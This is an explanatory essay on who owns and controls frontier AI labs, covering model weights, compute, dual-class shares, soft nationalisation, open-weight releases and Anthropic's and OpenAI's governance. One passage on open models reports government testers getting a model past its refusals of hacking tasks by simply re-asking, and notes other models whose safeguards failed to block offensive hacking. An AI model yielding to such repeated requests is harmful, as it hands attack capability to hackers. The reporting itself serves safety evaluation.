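# Who should own and control advanced AI: companies, states and the ways they acquire it

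## What can be owned in an AI capability, and what it means to control it

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These programs write software, answer questions, carry out research tasks and, increasingly, work unattended for hours at a time. A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains models at or near that level. In late 2026 there are only a handful, mostly private companies in the United States and China. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to large internet companies, and xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up that grew out of a hedge fund.

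Until early 2026, the question of who should own and direct such organisations interested mainly AI safety researchers and defence planners. Then the US Department of War fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute was really about whether the company or its military customer gets to draw the line between lawful use and safe use. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), but the buyers got very little say in its decisions.

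Both episodes show the difference between owning a laboratory and controlling what it makes. Producing and running an advanced model depends on several quite different things that can be owned.

### What a capability consists of

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model does its training tasks well. The finished weights hold nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The laboratory that trained the model normally keeps them on its own or rented machines. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit connection in under fifteen minutes. A laboratory can sell or license its weights. A thief can copy them perfectly and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Police with a warrant can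 also seize weights, but only the copies they find. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", nobody can recall them. The developer may still claim legal rights in the model but can no longer decide who runs it.

Someone who obtains a model's weights, lawfully or not, has only that version of the model, and needs all the other parts of an AI capability to make the next one.

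Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models. Nobody can copy a data centre or move it across a border overnight. It stands in one country and usually draws on that country's power grid, so a government that wants to inspect, ration or seize it knows where to find it. Laboratories buy some of their compute and rent much more. Anthropic's named contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI (another name for xAI) and three smaller suppliers total roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). The Tech Portal, working from the amended filing of November, put all the company's committed purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic depends on competitors for a good part of its hardware, since Google and SpaceXAI train rival models. Google is also one of Anthropic's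 largest shareholders.

Training data and code lie somewhere in between. The data come from the public web, publishers who license their archives, experts whom laboratories pay to write examples, and other AI models, so other people often hold rights in the contents of a laboratory's files. The code prepares the data, spreads a training run over many thousands of chips and tests the result. Data and code can be copied as easily as weights. A buyer can acquire them along with the company, and a government could seize them, but their usefulness to the government would depend on whether it had people who understood them.

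That understanding is mostly unwritten. Researchers remember which promising ideas failed at scale and what it looked like when a long training run began to go wrong. An employer can hire people with this know-how but cannot own it, and loses it when they leave. A state can make a company hand over a hard drive much more easily than it can make a researcher do good work. The Cairo Review applied this point to China, where the government can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can. It argued that a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. This prediction is based on incentives, and neither government had tested it when the article appeared.

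Customers use the model through a service, which is an app or a programming interface with accounts, payments, filters and logs around it. The laboratory usually runs the service, often on a cloud company's machines and partly through that company's sales channels. A buyer can acquire the service and a competitor can build a similar one, but the customers may not follow. Whoever controls the service may not be able to alter the weights but can decide at short notice who uses the model. The service is probably the easiest part for a government to control, since an order to a company with an office and a bank account may be enough. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, and it needed neither shares in the company nor the weights to do so. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggested that Amazon's cloud business had alerted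 officials to a possible way round the model's safeguards.

### Income, votes and the last word

A share in a company usually carries income rights, which are a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale, and voting rights, which are the power to elect directors and approve major decisions. In a company with one class of shares, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the dividends and a tenth of the votes. Several AI laboratories have separated these rights. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes of share. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have no ordinary votes.

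A right to income from an AI company need not come from owning shares. *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026) cites TechCrunch's reporting that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under a contract, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. Microsoft would keep that income, up to the contract's cap and until 2030, even if it sold all its OpenAI shares.

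Residual control is the right to decide whatever contracts and laws leave undecided. If a new model is far better at breaking into computers than anyone expected, and no law or contract covers the case, somebody has to choose whether to sell it, delay it or withhold it. In most companies the board of directors makes that choice, subject to whoever can replace the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has that power. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the commercial company's equity as of October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, but it alone appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. At Anthropic, a trust elects four of the seven directors, but the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

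All of these are legal rights, which do not by themselves give anyone operational control, the practical ability to train, change, release or shut down a model. Operational control depends on passwords, access to computing clusters and staff who habitually follow certain people's instructions. Companies and governments disagree most over one part of it, release authority, which is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. A person can have a great deal of operational control without owning a stake in the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly took no equity in the restructured company.

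The Cairo Review concluded from the events of 2026 that the contest is now over authority rather than ownership. That seems right for a release decision this week. Over a longer period, it understates how much votes matter, because the people with the passwords usually answer to a board, and voting or appointment rights determine who sits on that board.

### A small example

A hypothetical laboratory called Tarn has 1,000 shares. A pension fund owns 800 of them, which pay dividends but carry no votes. Two founders own 199, which carry one vote each. The government owns the last one, a golden share, which gives its holder special powers, usually a veto, out of proportion to its value. Tarn's golden share pays nothing, but it lets the government block a sale of the company or the release of any model that fails a security test. Tarn rents its chips from a cloud company that owns no shares in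 it but can, under the rental contract, suspend service at once if it suspects misuse.

Tarn makes a profit of £100 million and pays all of it out, so the fund receives about £80 million and the founders about £20 million. The founders' board then decides to release a new model, but the model fails the security test, the government objects, and the release does not happen. The fund owns four-fifths of the company but takes no part in the decision. A year later an improved version passes and goes on sale. The cloud company, which owns no part of Tarn, notices what looks like misuse and cuts the service off, overriding the board, the government and the fund. By evening no customer can reach the model.

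A state can gain ownership or control of a company like this in several ways. Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership. The government would take all 1,000 of Tarn's shares, or its weights, code and contracts, with or without compensation. Soft nationalisation is growing state control over privately owned laboratories without a transfer of ownership. Tarn's investors would keep their shares, but officials might acquire a right to test models before release and a say in who the customers are. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation but that soft nationalisation was already under way. For China it preferred the term "state steering", since Beijing has so many other means of control that it has less need to seize anything. "Soft nationalisation" is a vague term, because almost any regulation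 of a laboratory could count as a small degree of it. It is informative only when the speaker also names the decision that has moved from the company to the state.

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for a country or its citizens. It can just collect the income, as Tarn's pension fund does, or use any votes it has to push for what the government wants. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, which invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and became a significant minority shareholder, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

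### Who owns the main laboratories

Any list of owners' stakes goes out of date quickly, because existing holders' percentages shrink each time a laboratory sells new shares. Infobae reported that Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had meanwhile invested $64.6 billion for a 13% stake, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. In early November OpenAI received roughly $11 billion more, the first part of a new round. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% figure dates from October 2025. If its stake has shrunk in proportion to Microsoft's, it was near 23% by September 2026, though the Foundation's power over the board does not depend on the percentage.

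Amazon does not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns. In June, before the public share sale, Fortune (2026) reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Siegler generalizes from stakes like these in the title *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), which is largely fair as a description of income rights. Siegler concedes that the stakes are not controlling ones and attributes this to the alarm that control would raise. That may well be part of the reason, but the governance rules at OpenAI and Anthropic would also be an obstacle to control.

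xAI has stopped being a separate company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names SpaceX as its owner, and SpaceX itself went public in June 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) recounts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 67.4% after a funding round in late 2026, down from 81.65% in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires for a merger or a change to a company's articles, so if Liang's votes match his shares he can still pass either alone. The new shareholders in The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* include China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned.

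OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary listed companies, except that their founders hold shares with ten votes each.

| Laboratory | Legal form, late 2026 | Largest owners | Who holds the votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, not listed | Microsoft 24% (September 2026); OpenAI Foundation 26% (October 2025); SoftBank 13% (October 2026) | The Foundation appoints and removes all directors | Infobae; OpenAI; CNA |
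| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | Amazon and Google, each with over $100 billion of shares at the offer price | Co-founders' company has 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | The Tech Portal |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, which is listed | Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes (2025) | Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement |
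| Meta | AI group inside a listed company | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of the votes (2025) | Meta's 2025 proxy statement |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX | Elon Musk, who held most of SpaceX's votes before the listing | Axios and CBS News, for owner and listing |
| DeepSeek | Private company in Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng 67.4% (November 2026) | Liang, if votes follow shares | The Straits Times |

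In nearly every row a few founders, or a body that they set up, hold more of the votes than of the income. People who think these are the wrong hands, and people who think they are the right ones, have defended six broad positions:

- Private companies should own advanced AI and compete with one another, with some models open to everyone, so that no single owner dominates.
- Private companies should own it, but under charters that tie them to a public mission and let someone other than investors enforce it.
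- The public should hold shares in AI companies, through the state or a sovereign wealth fund, and receive part of the income.
- Companies should keep their ownership while the state directs the decisions that matter for security and safety.
- The state should own the most advanced systems and gather their development into a single national project.
- Several countries should own and govern the most advanced systems together, so that none of them holds the capability alone.

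## Competing private companies and openly released models

People who want to leave advanced AI to private companies mostly agree that it is powerful and may be dangerous, and they think this makes government ownership more worrying. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this case at length in 2026. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and news reports had described preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and the laboratories about federal stakes. R Street opposes outright nationalisation, minority stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

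The case has four premises: that competition finds better methods than planning, that rival owners check one another, that private owners check the state, and that ordinary law can deal with the harms. Any of them could be false even if the others are true.

### Competition as a search and as a race

R Street describes a market as a search for methods that work. Firms try out methods with their investors' money, many of the methods disappoint, and customers and capital move to the better ones. A planning office has to choose sooner and with less evidence, and the officials who made the choice have a reason to keep defending it. The argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's attack on central planning. Recent history gives it some support, since the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago.

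Prices have also fallen quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports the cost of hacking tests it ran in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

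Some of that saving may come from copying. In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, on an industrial scale. Distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

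A more serious difficulty is that companies compete to supply what customers will pay for. Customers pay to get capable models soon, while much of the harm from a misused model falls on other people. A laboratory that delays a release for three months of testing therefore bears the whole cost of the delay but gets a fraction of the benefit. An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites Anthropic's draft prospectus, in which the company reportedly described a continuous series of overlapping launches as inherent to staying at the frontier. Amodei had written a month earlier that developers must slow down. About 80% of Anthropic's computing commitments were reportedly non-cancellable, so a long pause could mean paying for idle machines. In formal models of racing, an extra competitor often, though not always, raises the risk.

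Defenders of the market can argue that governments race too, and that a national project would have a rival abroad but none at home to expose its mistakes. They are probably right, but a country's legislature can impose the same delay on all of its companies without owning any of them.

### How much rival owners check one another

Customers can go to a competitor if a company slants its model's answers, raises its prices or cuts them off. R Street thinks this choice matters most for speech, because people increasingly get their information from AI models. It quotes Greg Lukianoff, head of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, who warned that a government monopoly on advanced AI, or a small group of government-backed firms, could distort the production of knowledge.

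Customers' complaints can change a company's behavior faster than most regulators can. Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But people had to find out about the downgrade before they could complain, and outsiders cannot inspect a closed model to see what its owner has changed.

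The check also depends on rivals being independent of one another. R Street describes thousands of entrepreneurs pursuing different ideas, which fits the firms that build products on AI models. But the few frontier laboratories have ties to one another. Google, for example, owns a stake in its rival Anthropic.

R Street blames concentration largely on governments. It quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry comes to equate the public's interest with that of the companies it regulates. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airlines' routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines' hold on the board was so entrenched that only abolishing the board would help passengers, and Congress abolished it. Critics made a similar complaint about the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both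 promoted and regulated nuclear power.

These cases are good evidence that officials can end up protecting incumbents. They are weaker evidence about why so few companies train frontier models today, since the price of compute seems enough to explain that. Government involvement could make the concentration worse, but keeping government out would not bring in many new competitors.

### Private owners, the state and the missing mandate

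A private owner can refuse a government's demands, whereas the head of a state laboratory who did so would be disobeying an order. In early 2026 the Department of War pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company answered that it could not in good conscience agree. According to PC Gamer, it had a contract worth up to $200 million at stake. More than 300 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

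R Street gives two examples of officials using this kind of leverage. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night comedians' jokes about the president. R Street expects an official with a say in an AI company to put similar pressure on a model's answers.

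Emil Michael, the under-secretary who responded for the department, called Amodei a liar and said the department would not "bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". Michael was a party to the dispute, but his complaint raises a fair question about who gave the company its say.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, develops this objection from two 2024 essays, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Barkett finds that each writer denies being a prophet but then prophesies, presents AGI as the next step in history, acknowledges risks within an optimistic story, and implies that his own firm is indispensable without presenting it as a business. Barkett argues that the essays help create the authority they seem only to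 express. Governments also promote visions of the future, but voters can remove a government, while the companies have no such formal democratic accountability. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, similarly regard the companies' competing definitions of AGI as political instruments that help legitimise each firm's business model.

Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of their similarity. A close reading also cannot show whether the essays persuaded anyone. But the objection does not depend on their rhetoric, because unelected people at these companies decide when to release systems that affect people who never bought anything from them.

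When Anthropic declined to supply the department, the government could still buy from another company, so the refusal bound only Anthropic. Most businesses are free to turn down a customer and need no mandate to do so. Releasing a dangerous model is different because it exposes everybody to the danger. Defenders of private ownership can easily justify the refusal, but they need public rules to justify the release.

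Voters seem to want some government action on AI. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lau and colleagues read the result as a mandate to address AI policy but found it unclear what form that would take. Nothing in the poll suggests that voters asked for government ownership of the laboratories.

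### Harms that nobody can pay for afterwards

Adam Thierer of R Street told a congressional hearing that laws such as those on discrimination and data security already apply to AI systems. That is a good answer for many harms. If software unfairly rejects job applicants, they can sue, and a firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand.

The *Common Dreams* essay explains why this fails for catastrophes. Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The legal justification is that insurance, bonds and compensation funds can usually cover the rest. But all of these pay after the event, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody able to pay or nobody left to compensate.

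A company can have an incentive to take excessive risks even when the potential harm is well short of extinction. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model early, but the release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, twenty times the gain. But a court can take only what the company has, so the shareholders' expected loss is about $1 billion, and they do better by releasing the model.

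The essay proposes a federal licence, with independent testing before deployment and a power to halt training, which no computing contract could override. It also asks Congress to delay share offerings by frontier laboratories until such a law exists. It warns that once tens of millions of American households hold the shares through their pension and index funds, these investors will fight any attempt to slow down.

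R Street counts licensing among the harms of nationalisation because reviews slow newcomers and favour firms that can afford lawyers. The essay replies that licensing made medicines, aviation and nuclear power safer without destroying those industries. Both sides cite aviation, but Kahn's deregulation left aircraft certification in place.

The board he dismantled controlled routes and fares, while a separate agency kept checking that aircraft were safe to fly. A government can therefore leave prices and entry to the market and still test a product before it goes on sale. It cannot rely on lawsuits when the harm might be impossible to compensate, but that does not rule out private ownership, and the essay does not call for state ownership.

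### The case for releasing the weights

Some people who share R Street's fear of concentrated power think competition between closed companies does too little to limit it. They want developers to publish their models' weights, so that no owner has exclusive possession of the most capable models.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the performance of American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against such models.

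The signatories argue that start-ups and universities can build on a published model without paying to train one. Customers can adapt it, keep their data in-house and avoid dependence on one supplier. Outside researchers can examine it for faults. If there are only a few closed models, a failure in any one of them affects everyone who relies on it.

Companies already use open models in this way. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on the subject. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure is a poor estimate of the whole market because OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from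 a closed laboratory or run open models on their own machines.

Fortune (2026) asked whether the companies' support for open models was genuine. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it gains when more people can run them. OpenAI signed the letter while keeping its best models closed. The letter also leaves room for closed frontier models on the hardest problems, so it stops short of claiming that nobody should hold the most capable models exclusively. But if concentration is the danger, it is greatest with the most capable models, and the signatories' argument about single points of failure applies to those models too.

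Publishing a model's weights spreads control over that version only, and the developer can keep the next one closed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will run into funding difficulties. If they stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had but gradually fall behind.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of exclusive possession depends on how long it lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open model on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's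 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI measures general capability with its own index and collects its findings since 2025 in *Open-weight models*. Separate estimates for hacking come from AISI and from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability, average | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
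| May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 93 days | Raschka |
| December 2026 | General capability, best American open model | 177 days | Raschka |

These figures do not establish a trend, because the tests differ. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Tom's Hardware reported in late 2026 that tighter controls on chip rental and distillation might widen the Chinese laboratories' general lag to nine months.

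The true gap between closed and open models is probably somewhat larger than the gap estimated from scores. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and Interconnects finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. AISI, however, probably overstates the gap, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. Even allowing generously for these errors, keeping a model closed seems to give its owner a lead of months rather than years.

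Even when open models lag the frontier only briefly, not everyone can run the largest ones, which need specialised hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### The power to exclude and the power to recall

A company that keeps the only copy of a model behind its own service can refuse customers, monitor for misuse, fix faulty safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently gives up all of these powers when it publishes the weights.

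Two events in June 2026 show that governments have less control over openly released models than over those a company hosts. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, the company could not determine its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The next day the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, after which no government could have recalled it. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

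This gives a business in Tokyo or São Paulo a strong reason to favour open weights, but it gives anyone trying to stop hackers a strong reason to oppose them. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking at all, according to The Decoder. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

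The open letter's signatories concede that nobody can take back a published model, but say defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that equal access favours defenders in every field. He fears a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas defending a population takes years. He still opposes a ban on open weights and calls harmless open models a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and admits these would work only if they were global. Amodei's company sells closed models, so his position suits its business, but the virus example does not depend on his motives.

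Waiting has an advantage because a company can publish a closed model later if it proves harmless, but can't take back a harmful model once it is published. Supporters of open release can reply that withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is already available. That is true of models that trail the best open ones, but not of a model like Kimi K3, which set a new record for open models in hacking when it was released.

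Several American proposals try to keep the benefits of openness while controlling when models are released. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, urges the government to make safer open models a national priority. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting laboratories from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluators would have to catch any faults before release, because afterwards a laboratory could only publish a corrected model and ask people to switch.

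## Private companies bound to a public mission

A company that keeps its model closed can delay or withdraw it, so it matters who inside the company decides. Some people would let private investors own the income from advanced AI on condition that the people in control answer to a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim to work this way, though their approaches differ.

The argument for such companies starts with their need for capital. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised about $130 million in donations. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share offering and a private sale alongside it. Donors rarely give that much, but investors will provide it in return for a claim on profits, and many will accept few or no votes. Supporters conclude that a laboratory can raise money from investors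 without having to follow their instructions. Directors can also question a project while the model is still in training, before most regulators would hear of it.

A public mission constrains a private company only if the people bound to the mission can refuse a profitable decision and the people they refuse cannot simply remove them.

### Anthropic's shares and its trust

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus that tells investors what they are buying. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe the five classes of share in Anthropic's prospectus.

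| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |
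| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders.

The founders' claim on profits is far smaller. The shareholdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest in recent decades for a founder and chief executive taking a company public.

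The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders effectively choose those directors. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, four of the five trustee seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. To thezvi, the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fairly describes their careers, although they can presumably hire people who understand the models.

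The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. They must give advance notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and one member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. Stock exchange rules would normally keep an executive off the committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from the rule.

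### Who must agree

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive themselves, because the trust acts only through the directors it elects. To replace him, they would have to persuade or replace those directors, and the board would then vote. On a full board of seven, four votes are enough. The board, not the shareholders, hires and dismisses the chief executive, so the founders' 50.1% does not protect Amodei directly.

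The trust's margin is only one seat, though, and one of its four seats needs an additional approval, according to Zinner. If that seat were empty, the trust's directors and the founders' directors could split three to three. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties on the board under the charter in force before the offering. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei might be able to break a tie over his own dismissal, unless the usual conflict-of-interest rules prevented it.

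Delaying a model at a cost to profit is much easier, provided that management wants the delay, because executives can postpone a release without asking shareholders. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and in June it released a related model, Fable 5, to the public with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that the founders and the trust had agreed about Mythos, when the company believed it was ahead of its rivals. The episode is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence about what the trust can do when the founders disagree with it.

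If executives wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted to wait, the trustees could not order a delay, but the directors could by majority vote. Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. They would rely mostly on the company's own staff for test results.

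Founders who lost such a vote could try to abolish the trust. According to NPR, this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' 50.1% counts in the shareholder vote, all seven acting together would need no other shareholder's support.

The founders' special share probably does not count in a vote to abolish the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control rights, and thezvi read the prospectus similarly. The founders would hardly need the employees if their own special share were enough. The employees' Class E shares also vote only on limited matters, which seem likely to include abolishing the trust. But this is an inference from descriptions of the rule, and the wording of the charter would settle it.

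Even without the special share, the founders might have little trouble getting a majority. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, and Anthropic put about 5% into its own charitable fund. These are all Class N shares, so about a third of the company would normally have no vote. But any one of the seven founders can veto abolishing the trust. The trust is therefore quite safe from outside investors and from founders who can't persuade all the others, but much less safe if all the founders and most of the staff come to see it as an obstacle.

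In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper which pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The paper rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's partly because this power gave investors recourse if the trustees behaved badly. By November, the founders could veto such a termination. The change should reassure people who worry most about commercial pressure, but not those who worry about unaccountable trustees.

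The founders' special voting power will eventually end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the Class F share after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Ordinary shareholders will then elect the directors that the trust does not. The trust keeps its majority, and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Trustees chosen by earlier trustees would then hold most of the control.

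### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI first tried to limit its investors' income as well as their power. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

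In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were already examining the plan. They had a say because a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that rule. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

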